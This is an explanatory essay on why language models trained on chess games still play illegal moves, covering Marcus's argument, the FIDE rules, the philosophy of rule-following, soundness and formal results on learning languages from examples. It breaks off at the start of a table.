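# Why a model trained on millions of games can still break the rules, and what this shows about learning rules from examples

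## The dispute over models that play illegal moves

General-purpose large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are computer programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. That text includes chess instruction books, websites, the official rules, and records of the moves played in individual games. The models can therefore play chess by writing down moves, and some play it passably, but they also sometimes write moves that the rules forbid. Since at least 2023, researchers and programmers have argued about what these illegal moves show. Some hold that the models never learned the rules and only imitate the look of chess. Others answer that the models did learn the rules, and that the errors come from gaps in the training games, the design of the tests, or losing track of where the pieces stand.

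### An illegal capture

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the models lack the rules. One of his examples is a move by o3, an OpenAI model that writes out reasoning for itself before it answers. Playing White, o3 wrote "exd7+". Chess notation names each square by its column, or file (a to h), and its row, or rank (1 to 8). The move "exd7+" means that a pawn on the e-file captures the piece on d7, here a black knight, and attacks the black king from there.

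Pawns do capture that way, and o3 wrote the move in correct notation. But the pawn was pinned. It stood on the line between Black's queen and White's king, so moving it to d7 would have exposed the king to attack, which the rules forbid. To see that the capture is illegal, one has to consider the positions of the queen and king as well as those of the pawn and knight.

### The rules of chess and Othello

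The laws of chess from FIDE (2022), the game's international federation, give each piece its own way of moving. A rook moves along a file or rank, a bishop along a diagonal, and a queen along any of these. None of the three may pass over another piece. A knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side, and may pass over other pieces. The king moves one square. A pawn moves one square forward, or two on its first move, and captures diagonally forward. A pawn that reaches the far rank must turn into a queen, rook, bishop or knight, which is called promotion. A king under attack is in check, and a player may not make any move that leaves their own king in check.

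Two special moves depend on what happened earlier in the game. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook moves to the square the king crossed. Once the king or that rook has moved, the player permanently loses the right to castle with that rook. Castling is also illegal while a piece stands between the king and rook or an enemy piece attacks any square the king starts on, crosses or reaches. In an *en passant* capture, a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to stand beside it, as if that pawn had advanced only one. The player can make this capture only on the next turn. Two boards that look the same can therefore allow different moves. The board state, meaning everything that determines which moves are legal now, includes the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is and these rights.

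Othello has far fewer rules than chess. Researchers chose it for experiments because it is simpler but still has too many possible games for a model to memorise, as Kenneth Li explains in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). Two players take turns placing discs, black on one face and white on the other, on a board of 64 squares. According to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a move must outflank the opponent, meaning that the new disc and another of the same colour must enclose an unbroken straight row of enemy discs, which then flip. Black can open on C4, D3, E6 or F5. If Black picks C4, the white disc on D4 lies between two black ones and turns black. A game record contains only "C4", so anyone following the game from the record has to work out the flip.

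### Learning by prediction

Developers teach a model to play chess by training it to predict the next move in game records. They give it the start of a real game, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Each number opens a turn, White's move comes before Black's, N stands for knight, and a pawn move has no letter. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The training program compares these probabilities with the move the player made, perhaps Nc6, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make Nc6 more probable. It then repeats this for the next move, and the next game. Nobody labels moves as legal or illegal, but correct records contain no illegal moves, so a model that gives them probability predicts slightly worse. General-purpose models learn in the same way from text of every kind, of which chess is a small part.

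For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Aatish Bhatia (2026) trained a small model to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each training example gave the starting board as 16 symbols, followed by the tile moved at each step. Before training, most of the model's moves were impossible. After training on a million solved puzzles, it matched its teacher's moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards. Bhatia then gave it a board one move away from the solution. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It had given its first wrong moves a probability above 97 per cent.

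Bhatia attributes the impossible move to the training distribution, meaning which kinds of positions the model saw in training and how often. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. Every training solution passed through a nearly solved board just before it ended, but that board came at the end of a long list of moves, not as a starting position. The model played almost perfectly but made an impossible move on the easiest board, which is the same pattern at issue in chess.

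### A list of moves or a description of the board

One of two common ways to show a language model a chess game is to give it the game record, usually in a format called PGN. Mathieu Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, used a prompt that opened with the headings of an invented world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi and ended with "1.", for the model to continue. A model that plays from such a record isn't shown the board, so it has to work out the current position from all the moves so far, which is called state tracking. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* compares this to blindfold chess and reports that a suitably prompted ChatGPT played legally until about move 20 or 30 before its play broke down.

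The other way is to write out the position in FEN, a one-line code. Dann Corbit (1999), in *Full definition for FEN*, reproduces the standard. After 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 the line reads:

`rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The first field lists the ranks from the eighth down to the first, with capitals for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. So "2p5" is a rank with two empty squares, a black pawn and five more empty squares. The "b" means that Black is to move, "KQkq" that both players still have the right to castle kingside and queenside, and the dash that no pawn has just advanced two squares. The last two numbers count moves and do not affect how a piece may move. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this format in a chess test, where it gives a model a FEN string and asks for the best move.

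A FEN string gives the model the current position directly, so an illegal move can't come from losing track of earlier moves. The model still has to read the string correctly and apply the rules to the position.

### Marcus's argument in steps

Marcus gives a second example besides the pinned pawn. When asked whether a queen can jump over a knight, ChatGPT said no and explained why, but it moved a queen over a knight in a game that a reader, Jonty Westphal, sent to Marcus. Marcus then asked Acher, a computer scientist in France, to try o3. According to the account Marcus quotes, Acher got o3 to make illegal moves after four moves and after six, and thought it played very poorly.

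Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The models have seen millions of chess games, and the written rules as well.
2. A learner that abstracts rules would have the rules of chess by now.
3. The models still play illegal moves.
4. So the models do not abstract rules.

Marcus argues that the models lack a world model, which he defines as a lasting, updatable internal representation of the things in some part of the world. A conventional chess program has an explicit one. It stores the board, updates it after every move and generates candidate moves from it. Even Stockfish, a leading program that uses a neural network to judge positions, generates its moves with ordinary code, as far as Marcus can tell from its source. A language model contains no table of pieces that a programmer could point to. On Marcus's account, it gets through the opening because the usual first moves recur so often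 in its training text, and it makes illegal moves in the middle of the game because positions there are mostly new.

In the chess passages, Marcus writes that a model "never fully abstracts the game", which allows that it may have learned the rules partially or unreliably. Later in the essay, he extends the claim to every subject: "Everything that they do is through mimicry". A few illegal moves could support the claim about chess, but they would be far from enough to support the general one.

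The steps also depend on the unlisted assumption that a player who knows the rules does not break them. But people who know chess do sometimes play illegal moves. Under FIDE's laws, the opponent gets two extra minutes for the first offence, and a second normally loses the game. Marcus would have to reply that the models make a different kind of error. The essay says of the queen that jumped a knight, "No experienced human chess player would ever try to do that."

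### The opposite expectation

Many researchers expected a model to learn the rules by learning to predict moves. There are too many possible games for any model to store, so a model that must predict moves in games it has never seen would do best by working out the state of the board and what the pieces can do. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, attributes a general form of this idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who speculated that language models develop abstract models of the world from language alone.

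Li imagines a crow outside a window that hears two people call out their Othello moves but never sees the board. After many games the crow begins to call out moves too, nearly all of them legal. It might have learned only which calls tend to follow which. But if someone found seeds on the windowsill arranged to match the current position, and moving the seeds changed the crow's next call, that would show the crow had been using them as a board. Li and colleagues looked for something like the seeds inside Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Andrew Ng, in *Does AI understand the world*, called their work "a compelling demonstration" that language models build world models. Mitchell is more cautious, because later work on the same model suggested that it uses many narrow local rules that together usually give the right board.

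Like Marcus, this camp accepts premise 2 and expects a learner that can abstract rules to find them if it sees enough games. The two sides disagree about whether the models have found the rules.

Marcus also compares models with people in his essay, quoting Peter Voss, who helped coin the term "artificial general intelligence". Voss proposes that such a system should learn a new job with no more time or input than a human needs. Applied to games, the claim is that people have better sample efficiency, meaning that they need much less experience to reach the same level. The World Othello Federation heads its explanation of the rules "A minute to learn", but people spend that minute learning from words rather than from watching games, so it cannot by itself show how well they infer rules from examples. Mitchell guesses that the difference arises because limits on memory, speed and energy force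 people to form compact, general models, while a large network has room for an enormous number of special cases.

### Where evidence could bear on the argument

Premise 1 concerns the training data, which companies mostly keep secret. As an exception, Simon Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper from December 2023, which states that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, all by players rated at least 1800 on the Elo scale used in competitive chess. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of games, and it is about GPT-4, not o3. The "millions" are Marcus's estimate, though a plausible one. Researchers who train models only on game records avoid this uncertainty because they know exactly what the training data contains.

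Those models are also relevant to premise 2, because they show what this type of learner extracts from a known number of games. The logical question of whether a record of legal games is enough to determine the rules is relevant too, because such a record shows the moves players made but never identifies the moves they could not have made. Studies of how people learn unfamiliar games test the comparison with humans.

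Premise 3 needs counts, since a single illegal move proves only that illegal moves occur. The examples of o3 conflict. In *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, a player tried one game against each major model, and only o3 and one other finished without hallucinating. Acher had chosen moves to cause an error, and in *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess* got an illegal move from OpenAI's next model with a sequence of four moves, but called it "a very specific example". *LLM Chess* (2025) tested more than 50 models and found that only the most powerful reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random.

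Counting illegal moves is also difficult. In Acher's 2023 study, 70 of 439 games by one OpenAI model against Stockfish ended in an illegal move. In 49 of the 70, the "move" was "1-0", the notation for a win by White. The model was playing Black in nearly all of these games, usually in a lost position, so the entries could be read as resignations. A few other illegal moves were promotions that lacked the letter for the new piece, which Acher attributed partly to the limit on the length of the model's answers. Models also change. Scott Alexander had objected to Marcus's earlier lists of failures on the grounds that models keep getting better, and Marcus granted in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that this was true as far as it went.

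The step from premise 3 to the conclusion depends on why a model goes wrong. Marcus treats errors about the board and errors about the rules as one failure, but a model could apply the rules correctly to a board it has reconstructed wrongly. Researchers can separate the two by giving a model the same positions as move lists and as FEN strings. They can also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read facts, such as the piece on a given square, from a network's internal activity. A model could also have the right board but possibly only a set of habits that agree with the rules in familiar play, which researchers can test for using positions unlike any in the training games.

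## What counts as following a rule

Suppose a model has only a set of habits that agree with the rules of chess in familiar play. One person may say that it follows the rules and another that it does not, even if they agree about every move it makes, because the phrase can mean at least four things:

1. stating the rule;
2. acting in accord with the rule;
3. acting in accord with the rule because one grasps it;
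4. never breaking the rule in any possible case.

### Stating a rule

A model can state a rule and then break it, as in Marcus's example of the queen and the knight. People also fail to do what they can state. In what psychologists call goal neglect, someone understands an instruction and can repeat it but doesn't try to carry it out. Elisa, Balaguer-Ballester and Parris (2016), in *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, found that inattention predicted how adults from the general population did on a test of goal neglect.

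A person can also play chess well without being able to state every rule. Zaragatski's *The 7 most illegal chess moves of all time* recounts a game from Viktor Korchnoi's 1974 match against Anatoly Karpov. Korchnoi had a winning position but was unsure of the castling rules, so he had to find the arbiter to ask whether he could castle. He could, and Karpov soon resigned. Korchnoi momentarily couldn't state the rule, but few people would conclude that he didn't know how to play chess. Asking a model to recite the rules is therefore a poor test of how it will play.

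### Conforming to a rule and following it

An action accords with a rule if it fits the rule, whatever the reason for the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If the rule is "add 2", writing 12 next accords with it and writing 13 doesn't.

A parrot could learn to say "e4", "Nf3" and "Bb5", White's first three moves in a common opening (B stands for bishop). All three are legal against Black's usual replies. But if Black moves the pawn on the c-file two squares and then one more, it lands on c4 and blocks the bishop's path to b5. The parrot would still say "Bb5", which is now an illegal move.

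The distinction between conforming to a rule and following it goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to PhilPapers' *Rule-Following*, a rule in his sense is something an action can accord with or not, and a person's grasp of the rule can help produce and explain the action. The parrot's first two moves accord with the rules of chess, but a grasp of those rules doesn't explain why the parrot made them.

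Boghossian (2008), in *Epistemic Rules*, argues that conforming to a rule is neither sufficient nor necessary for following it. It is not sufficient because any behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules, and nobody follows them all. (Saul Kripke developed a related point into a sceptical argument that no fact settles which rule a person is following.) Conforming is not necessary because people can fail to conform to a rule they are following, either because they don't recognise that the rule applies or because they make an error in carrying it out.

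Wilfrid Sellars described something between the parrot and a person who means to keep a rule. In a 1974 passage that the blog Waggish quotes in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, he calls it pattern-governed behaviour. It shows a pattern because something has reinforced tendencies to produce the pattern and extinguished tendencies to depart from it, and nobody has to intend the pattern. Next-move prediction fits this description well, since training makes the recorded moves more probable. A model's legal moves can therefore be more than luck even if the model intends nothing.

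But much depends on which pattern the training reinforced. The parrot's trainer rewarded three words, which happened to be legal because of how people usually reply. A model trained to match the moves in game records might also have learned a pattern that matches the rules only most of the time.

On a stricter view, following a rule requires an intention to keep it. Counting legal moves could never show that a model follows rules in this sense, because it wouldn't show whether the model has intentions at all. Boghossian distinguishes a person following a rule from a calculator computing a function, but thinks they share a core, and experimenters can test for something like it. Take the rule that a player may not move a pinned piece if this exposes the king. A model grasps this rule, in a sense that doesn't require intentions, if its internal activity differs according to whether a piece is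 pinned, that difference stops it from making the illegal move, and the same thing happens in positions unlike those in its training games. The last condition is rule generalisation, which means applying a rule correctly in cases unlike those it was learned from.

### Rules that make up a game and rules of conduct

The philosopher John Searle divided rules into two kinds. Regulative rules govern an activity that could exist without them, as a ban on turning right at a red light governs driving. Constitutive rules create the activity they govern. Without the rules of chess, a person could still push a piece of wood two squares forward, but that would not be a chess move.

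Searle wrote that playing chess consists in acting in accordance with the rules, or at least a large subset of them. Reiland, in *Constitutive Rules*, objects that someone who has never learned chess may happen to push a pawn one square forward without playing chess. People can also break some rules and still be playing. If a player castles with both hands, which the laws forbid, the game still advances to the new position. But an illegal pawn move doesn't count as a move in the game, so the position stays as it was.

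Conforming perfectly to the rules of a game might not amount to playing it. *The Background of Constitutive Rules* (Argumenta, 2018) describes a thought experiment by Hubert Schwyzer in which a priest enacts chess once a year to learn the will of the gods. If White checkmates Black, the crops will flourish. Every move is legal, but nobody wins or loses. Experiments that count legal moves therefore test whether a model has learned how the pieces may move, which is narrower than playing chess.

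A grandmaster who touches the wrong piece breaks a different sort of rule. FIDE's laws require a player who deliberately touches a piece to move it if it has a legal move. According to ChessTV's *World Cup 2025 Controversy*, video appeared to show the grandmaster Parham Maghsoodloo touching his king and then moving a pawn at the 2025 World Cup. FIDE defines an illegal move as one that breaks the articles on how the pieces move or on check. The rule about touching is in a separate article, so this would not be an illegal move, although the headline calls it one. Even if Maghsoodloo did touch the king, that would be no evidence that he doesn't know how kings and pawns move.

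FIDE partly mixes the two kinds of rule. It penalises using two hands for one move, or pressing the clock without moving, as if it were an illegal move. A count of penalties in human tournaments would therefore include offences that a language model, which only writes its moves, cannot commit.

### Soundness

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, give an exact form to the idea of never breaking a rule, and call it soundness. Let *s* be a sequence of moves from the start of a game, and let *W(s)* be the set of moves that the rules allow next. The sequence is legal if every move in it was allowed when it was played. Let *m(s)* be the move that the model chooses after *s*. The model is sound if and only if:

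*for every legal sequence s for which W(s) is not empty, m(s) belongs to W(s).*

This means that the model picks a legal continuation whenever a legal game has one. The condition about *W(s)* excludes games that have ended in checkmate or stalemate, where no legal move exists.

The definition applies to a model together with a way of choosing moves. A language model that always takes the most probable move could be sound even if it gave illegal moves a small probability. If the same model drew its moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, it would eventually write an illegal one.

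The legal-move rate is an average over the positions tested, whereas soundness requires a legal move after every legal sequence, including those from games that no sensible player would play. A model can make a thousand legal moves and still be unsound, because one illegal move is enough to disprove soundness. Balogh and Jelasity's models trained on the largest sets of games made between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent legal moves in test games, but none was sound.

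A program that picks at random from a list of all legal moves is sound, although it plays terribly. A player can also be sound without knowing every rule, since one that never tries to castle can't castle illegally.

Suppose an engine uses a neural network to propose moves and ordinary code to delete the illegal ones. If the code is correct, the engine plays only legal moves because of the rules written into the code, so its perfect record doesn't show whether the network has learned any rules. To find out, a tester has to count the network's illegal proposals before the code deletes them.

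Human players are not sound either, so if knowing the rules of chess required soundness, nobody would know them. By themselves, Marcus's examples of illegal moves show only that the models that made them aren't sound.

### From moves to games

A small difference in the legal-move rate makes a large difference over a whole game. If each first attempt is legal with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of *n* legal attempts in a row is *p* to the power *n*. At a rate of 99.5 per cent, a player has about an 82 per cent chance (0.995^40) of making 40 moves without an illegal attempt. At 98 per cent, the chance falls to about 45 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, the player needs a rate of about 99.975 per cent, or one illegal attempt in roughly 4,000 moves.

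| Legal-move rate | Clean game of 20 moves | Clean game of 40 moves | Clean game of 80 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| 98% | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 99.975% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

The calculation assumes that every move carries the same risk and that illegal attempts are independent of one another. Neither assumption is realistic. The risk varies because opening moves are familiar, while a player in check may have only one or two legal moves. This variation alone changes the result very little. If 39 of the 40 moves carried no risk and one carried a 20 per cent risk, the average legal-move rate would still be 99.5 per cent, and the chance of a clean game would be 80 per cent instead of 82.

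The legal-move rate doesn't show how many games are free of illegal attempts, so a tester who wants that number has to count those games directly. Errors tend to cluster, because a model that has lost track of a bishop may go wrong each time the bishop matters. Suppose a model plays 100 games of 40 moves each with a legal-move rate of 99.5 per cent, and the tester asks again after each illegal attempt. The model makes 20 illegal attempts in 4,000 moves. If they fall in 20 different games, 80 games are clean, but if they all fall in one game, 99 are.

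The risk of an illegal move can also rise suddenly. Balogh and Jelasity trained their models on games of at most 150 moves, and many of the models became extremely unreliable once a game went beyond that length. The legal-move rate in shorter games would not have predicted this.

### Five causes of an illegal move

Suppose that a model, rather than the parrot, writes "Bb5" when a black pawn on c4 blocks the bishop's path. There are at least five possible explanations:

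- It doesn't know the rule that a bishop may not pass over another piece.
- It knows the rule but has lost the board, and treats the pawn as if it were still on c5.
- It has the rule and the board right, but slips in applying the rule and plays the familiar move.
- It chose a legal move, perhaps the capture of the pawn on c4, but wrote it in the wrong notation.
- It broke the rule deliberately.

Only the first of these means that the model lacks the rule. The lost board and the slip match the two ways Boghossian says someone can fail to conform to a rule while following it. A deliberate breach requires some grasp of the rule, because nobody can set out to break a rule they don't have.

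*Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* describes capture errors, a kind of slip in which a more practised or more noticeable action replaces a similar one that the person intended. For example, someone turns on a computer to pay a bill and starts answering emails instead. A model that plays "Bb5" because it nearly always follows "Nf3" in the training games may be making a similar error. But if a model "slips" whenever the usual move is illegal, it is no different from the parrot. Calling an error a slip is more convincing if such errors are rare and the model applies the same rule correctly in other unfamiliar positions.

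Ambiguous notation can also make it hard to judge whether a model has followed the rules. If two knights can reach f3, FIDE's notation requires the player to indicate which one moves, for example with "Ngf3" for the knight on the g-file. A model that writes only "Nf3" may be describing a legal move, but a program checking its answer can't determine which knight to move. Balogh and Jelasity avoid this problem with a notation that gives the starting square and the destination, such as "g1f3".

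FIDE does not treat all badly expressed moves alike. When players adjourn a game, one of them writes down the next move, seals it in an envelope, and loses if it is ambiguous or illegal. But a player with impaired vision who announces a move aloud may correct a slip of the tongue before the opponent's clock starts. A test that rejects every badly written move is closer to the rule for sealed moves.

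### The standard that people meet

People make illegal moves, and FIDE's laws set out what happens when they do. The arbiter restores the previous position, and the player must make a legal move with the same piece if it has one. A first offence carries a two-minute penalty, or one minute in rapid and blitz chess, which are played with less time. A second offence loses the game, unless the opponent could not possibly give checkmate, in which case the game is drawn.

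An illegal move is complete only when the player presses the clock. A player who puts a bishop on the wrong square and takes it back before pressing it has not committed an offence, although the touch-move rule still applies. A legal-move rate based on first attempts is stricter, because it counts an error even if the model would have corrected it when asked again.

In rapid and blitz games with little supervision, an illegal move stands unless the arbiter steps in or the opponent objects before replying. FIDE's Arbiters' Commission gives an example in which Black makes an illegal king move and nobody notices. White then promotes a pawn, Black objects to that move, and the arbiter rejects the objection and lets the game continue.

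Top players make illegal moves too, at least when they are short of time. At the World Blitz Championship in 2017, Magnus Carlsen put Ernesto Inarkiev's king in check with a rook. According to Reiland, Inarkiev illegally ignored the check and gave check with a knight, and Carlsen moved his king without claiming a win. Inarkiev then stopped the clock and said Carlsen had made an illegal move. According to CHESS Magazine's *Changing the Rules* (2018), the point went to Inarkiev at first, but later to Carlsen, once it was clear who had broken the rules first.

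Incidents like this can't give a rate, because nobody counts the legal moves that go with them. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) provides a rough figure, although it studied a different question. In its experiment, 17 experts and 17 novices each looked at four chess positions designed to suggest a familiar but inferior move. The novices were active club players without a rating. The players had up to three minutes for each position and could see the board throughout. One of the novices' 68 answers was an illegal move, which was excluded from the analysis. The paper reports no illegal moves among the experts' 68 answers.

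The novices' legal-move rate was therefore about 98.5 per cent. This rests on only one error, though, so the true rate of illegal moves could plausibly be anywhere from well under 0.1 per cent to about 8 per cent. The result also doesn't carry over to whole games, because the positions were unusual and each was a separate problem. It does show that active players can choose an illegal move even when they can see the board and have time to think. A fair comparison for a model given a FEN string would be people who can see the board, and for a model given only the game record, people playing blindfold.

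## Why a record of games does not settle the rules

Any set of examples fits more than one rule, so strictly speaking, even millions of games don't contain enough information to pick out the rules of chess. Marcus's argument requires that they do, because it assumes that a learner able to abstract rules would have learned the rules of chess from those games.

### Plus and quus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an arithmetic example that Saul Kripke used to make this point in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that in the past they used "+" to mean quaddition, or "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every earlier sum fits both operations. The sceptic argues that if they want to go on as before, they should answer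 5.

Kripke calls this proposal "absolutely wild" but not logically impossible. His sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition. Citing the instructions they learned at school doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of those instructions in the same way. Kripke also considers and rejects the reply that addition is the simpler hypothesis.

Someone learning chess from games faces an easier problem than the one Kripke's sceptic raises. FIDE's written laws settle what the rules are, so the only question is whether a learner could find them from the examples. Simplicity may be a good guide to finding them, even if it doesn't answer the sceptic.

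### Chess with three queens

Because pawns can promote, a chess player can have several queens at once. A "frozen queens" version of chess could add the rule that a player with three or more queens may not move any of them. If no player in a record of games ever has three queens, every game in the record is legal under both the real rules and this version.

A bigger record would refute the frozen queens rule. In *rarest-move-in-chess*, the YouTuber paralogical counted the 342 billion moves in 5.16 billion rated games played on the website Lichess between July 2014 and December 2023. For 63,199 queen moves, the notation had to give both the file and the rank of the starting square. That happens only when at least three queens of one colour can reach the same square, so each of these moves breaks the rule. But it is easy to write another exception. No capture by a bishop in those games needed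 its full starting square in the notation, so a rule that forbids such captures fits every move in the record. According to *Aix*, a post about a tool for searching the Lichess games, the collection grows by about 100 million games a month. New games may refute any one exception of this kind, but there are far too many possible positions for a record to refute every such exception.

Some false rules are even harder to refute. One hypothetical example is a "retreating pawns" rule, which would also let a player with three or more queens move a pawn one square backwards onto an empty square. No sequence of legal moves could contradict this rule, because it only adds to what players may do. A game record shows that nobody moved a pawn backwards, but not that the move was forbidden. This matters for the dispute about illegal moves because a model that had learned the frozen queens rule would pass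 up some legal moves, while one that had learned the retreating pawns rule could play illegal ones.

A learner needs something besides the record to choose between the candidates. A preference for simple rules would reject both of these, since each is chess with an extra clause. But real chess has odd extra clauses too, and a learner that rejected them all would reject *en passant* until it saw an example. What counts as simple also depends on the concepts a learner starts with. "Queens can't jump" is a short rule for someone who already thinks in terms of pieces and squares. For a network that starts with neither, it might be simpler to store which moves tend to follow which.

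### Naming a language from examples

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could identify a language from valid sentences alone. In his model a language is any set of strings of symbols, so the set of all legal chess games counts as one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe the problem as a contest. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually show every string. After each string the learner guesses which language was picked. It succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is right. It never sees an invalid string, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are right.

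Gold proved that no method can succeed for every language in some fairly simple classes. One such class is the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a proof that uses whole numbers instead of sentences. In a simplified version, one candidate language is the set of all whole numbers, including the negative ones, and each of the others consists of some whole number and all those above it.

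1. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must at some point guess "0 and up", or it would fail if that were the answer.
2. When it does, the adversary shows −1 and carries on upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and up".
3. The adversary then shows −2, and continues like this for ever.

Every whole number eventually appears, so the right answer is "all whole numbers". But the learner makes infinitely many wrong guesses and never settles on it. It could avoid this by guessing "all whole numbers" from the start, but then it would fail whenever the answer was "0 and up", because no valid example could show that its guess was too broad. For the same reason, valid examples cannot refute the retreating pawns rule. *Language identification in the limit* points out that invalid examples would remove the difficulty, because the learner could guess "all whole numbers" until it was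 told that, say, −4 did not belong.

If the list of possible rule sets is finite, some method will always find the right one eventually, but no fixed number of examples is sure to be enough. A learner deciding between chess with and without *en passant* could assume the capture is illegal until it sees one, but it can't know in advance how long that will take.

Gold's theorem is about classes of languages, so it doesn't show that chess in particular is unlearnable. A learner that always answers "chess" identifies chess without seeing any games. Balogh and Jelasity cite Gold for the view that a model can't learn from samples to produce all the valid sequences and no others, even for regular languages. This is true of a method that must work for every regular language, but a method can still succeed on one of them.

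### Producing only valid strings

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's contest but changed the learner's task. After each example, the learner must produce a valid string that it hasn't seen, rather than name the language. It succeeds if all its strings are valid from some point onwards. With the whole numbers this is easy, because the learner can add one to the largest number so far. The result is valid whether the answer is "−5 and up" or "all whole numbers", so the learner never needs to find out which is correct.

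They proved that one method works for any list of candidates, even an infinite one, provided that each candidate language is itself infinite. In outline:

1. After *t* examples, the learner takes the first *t* candidates and discards any that lacks one of the examples.
2. It goes down the remaining candidates in order and keeps each one only if all its strings also belong to every remaining candidate before it.
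3. It produces a new string from the last candidate it kept.

Suppose the true language is tenth on the list. If one of the nine candidates before it leaves out part of the true language, the learner will eventually see an example that the candidate lacks and discard it. Once all such candidates are gone, the learner always keeps the true language at step 2. The last candidate it keeps is then either the true language or a part of it, so the new string is valid.

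The drawback is that the learner may end up using only a small part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that the definition allows the learner to leave out some valid strings. A chess learner could meet the definition by writing only games in which nobody castles or promotes a pawn.

A chess model has less freedom, because its opponent makes half the moves. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also consider learners that have to continue a string someone else began. Their theorem still holds if every candidate language allows arbitrarily long continuations of that string. Some fixed number of examples is always enough when the list of candidate languages is finite and the learner can choose which string to produce, but there may be no such number when it has to continue a given string, even with only two candidates. In some chess positions, for example, an *en passant*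 capture is the only way out of check, so without that rule the position would be checkmate. A learner that had seen only games without *en passant*, however many, could not tell whether to capture or to treat the game as over.

### From the theorems to a trained network

Neither theorem predicts what a network will do after, say, 16 million games. Gold's negative result is too pessimistic a guide to learning from real games, because it assumes an adversary who orders the examples to mislead the learner. Chess players don't choose their moves to mislead the learner, and how often they make each move is useful information.

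Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result is too optimistic a guide to what a network will learn from game records. It guarantees that a learner given an infinite list of examples will produce only valid strings after some finite number of them, but it sets no limit on that number, and the learner has no way to determine when it has seen enough. The result also requires every valid string to appear eventually, whereas players choose moves that help them win, so much of legal play never appears in the records. The method compares all the examples so far with an explicit list of candidate languages, but a network has no such list, and its training only makes small adjustments to its internal numbers.

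Chess doesn't even meet the theorem's condition that the language be infinite. FIDE's laws declare a draw after 75 moves by each player without a capture or a pawn move, so the number of possible games is finite, though enormous. But the theorem does show that a lack of invalid examples doesn't by itself make soundness impossible.

### Illegal moves and terrible moves

Game records don't label illegal moves, but they provide some indirect evidence of what the rules forbid. If queens could jump over knights, players would have won many pieces that way. When players never make an attractive move, it is probably illegal. This evidence should be plentiful for the two moves Marcus describes, the queen that jumped over a knight and the capture by a pinned pawn, so a gap in the game records is a poor explanation for either.

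The evidence is much weaker for moves nobody would want to make. The rules allow a player to give away a queen for nothing, but not to move the king into check. Strong players do neither, so both kinds of move are missing from their games. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a model trained to predict moves in such games can't distinguish illegal moves from bad ones.

A model that has learned only what strong players like to do may still play legally in ordinary play, because it avoids both illegal moves and bad ones. It would be more likely to break the rules when every legal move is bad. If the only way out of check loses the queen, for example, the model may give more probability to an illegal move that looks better.

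Balogh and Jelasity tried to supply the missing information by training some models to spread their probability evenly over all the squares a player could legally move from, and then over all the squares the chosen piece could legally reach. For models trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, the share of illegal moves in test games fell from 0.15 per cent with ordinary training to 0.02 per cent. For models trained on 10 million games of random legal moves, it stayed at about 0.15 per cent. One would expect this difference if models trained on human games were confusing illegal moves with bad ones, because random games already include terrible moves. Some researchers train Othello models on random games for this reason. But with only 500,000 expert games, the new training reduced the share of illegal moves only slightly, from 3.6 to 3.3 per cent. Models trained in the new way on large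 sets were also especially likely to fail in games longer than those in training.

Good players' games also seldom reach an end set by the rules. About 94 per cent of those 500,000 expert games stop earlier, usually soon after a serious mistake, because a player resigns, the players agree a draw or, rarely, someone runs out of time. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether models would mark the end of a game at checkmate or stalemate and no earlier. After ordinary training on the expert games, a model did so in 4 per cent of games, compared with 19 per cent for a model trained on 500,000 random games. The early endings can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on 8 million games played to the end by chess programs did so in 25 per cent of games, compared with 68 per cent for one trained on 10 million random games.

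### Rules that rarely matter

Even legal moves can be rare. *Games analyzed* reports the number of *en passant* captures in 448,306 games played on Lichess in November 2013. Paralogical counted underpromotions, or promotions to a rook, bishop or knight instead of a queen. A forum post, *underpromotion statistics*, covers 14 million games between players rated above 2000 and uses Stockfish to judge when underpromotion was the best move.

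| Event | Average frequency | Source |
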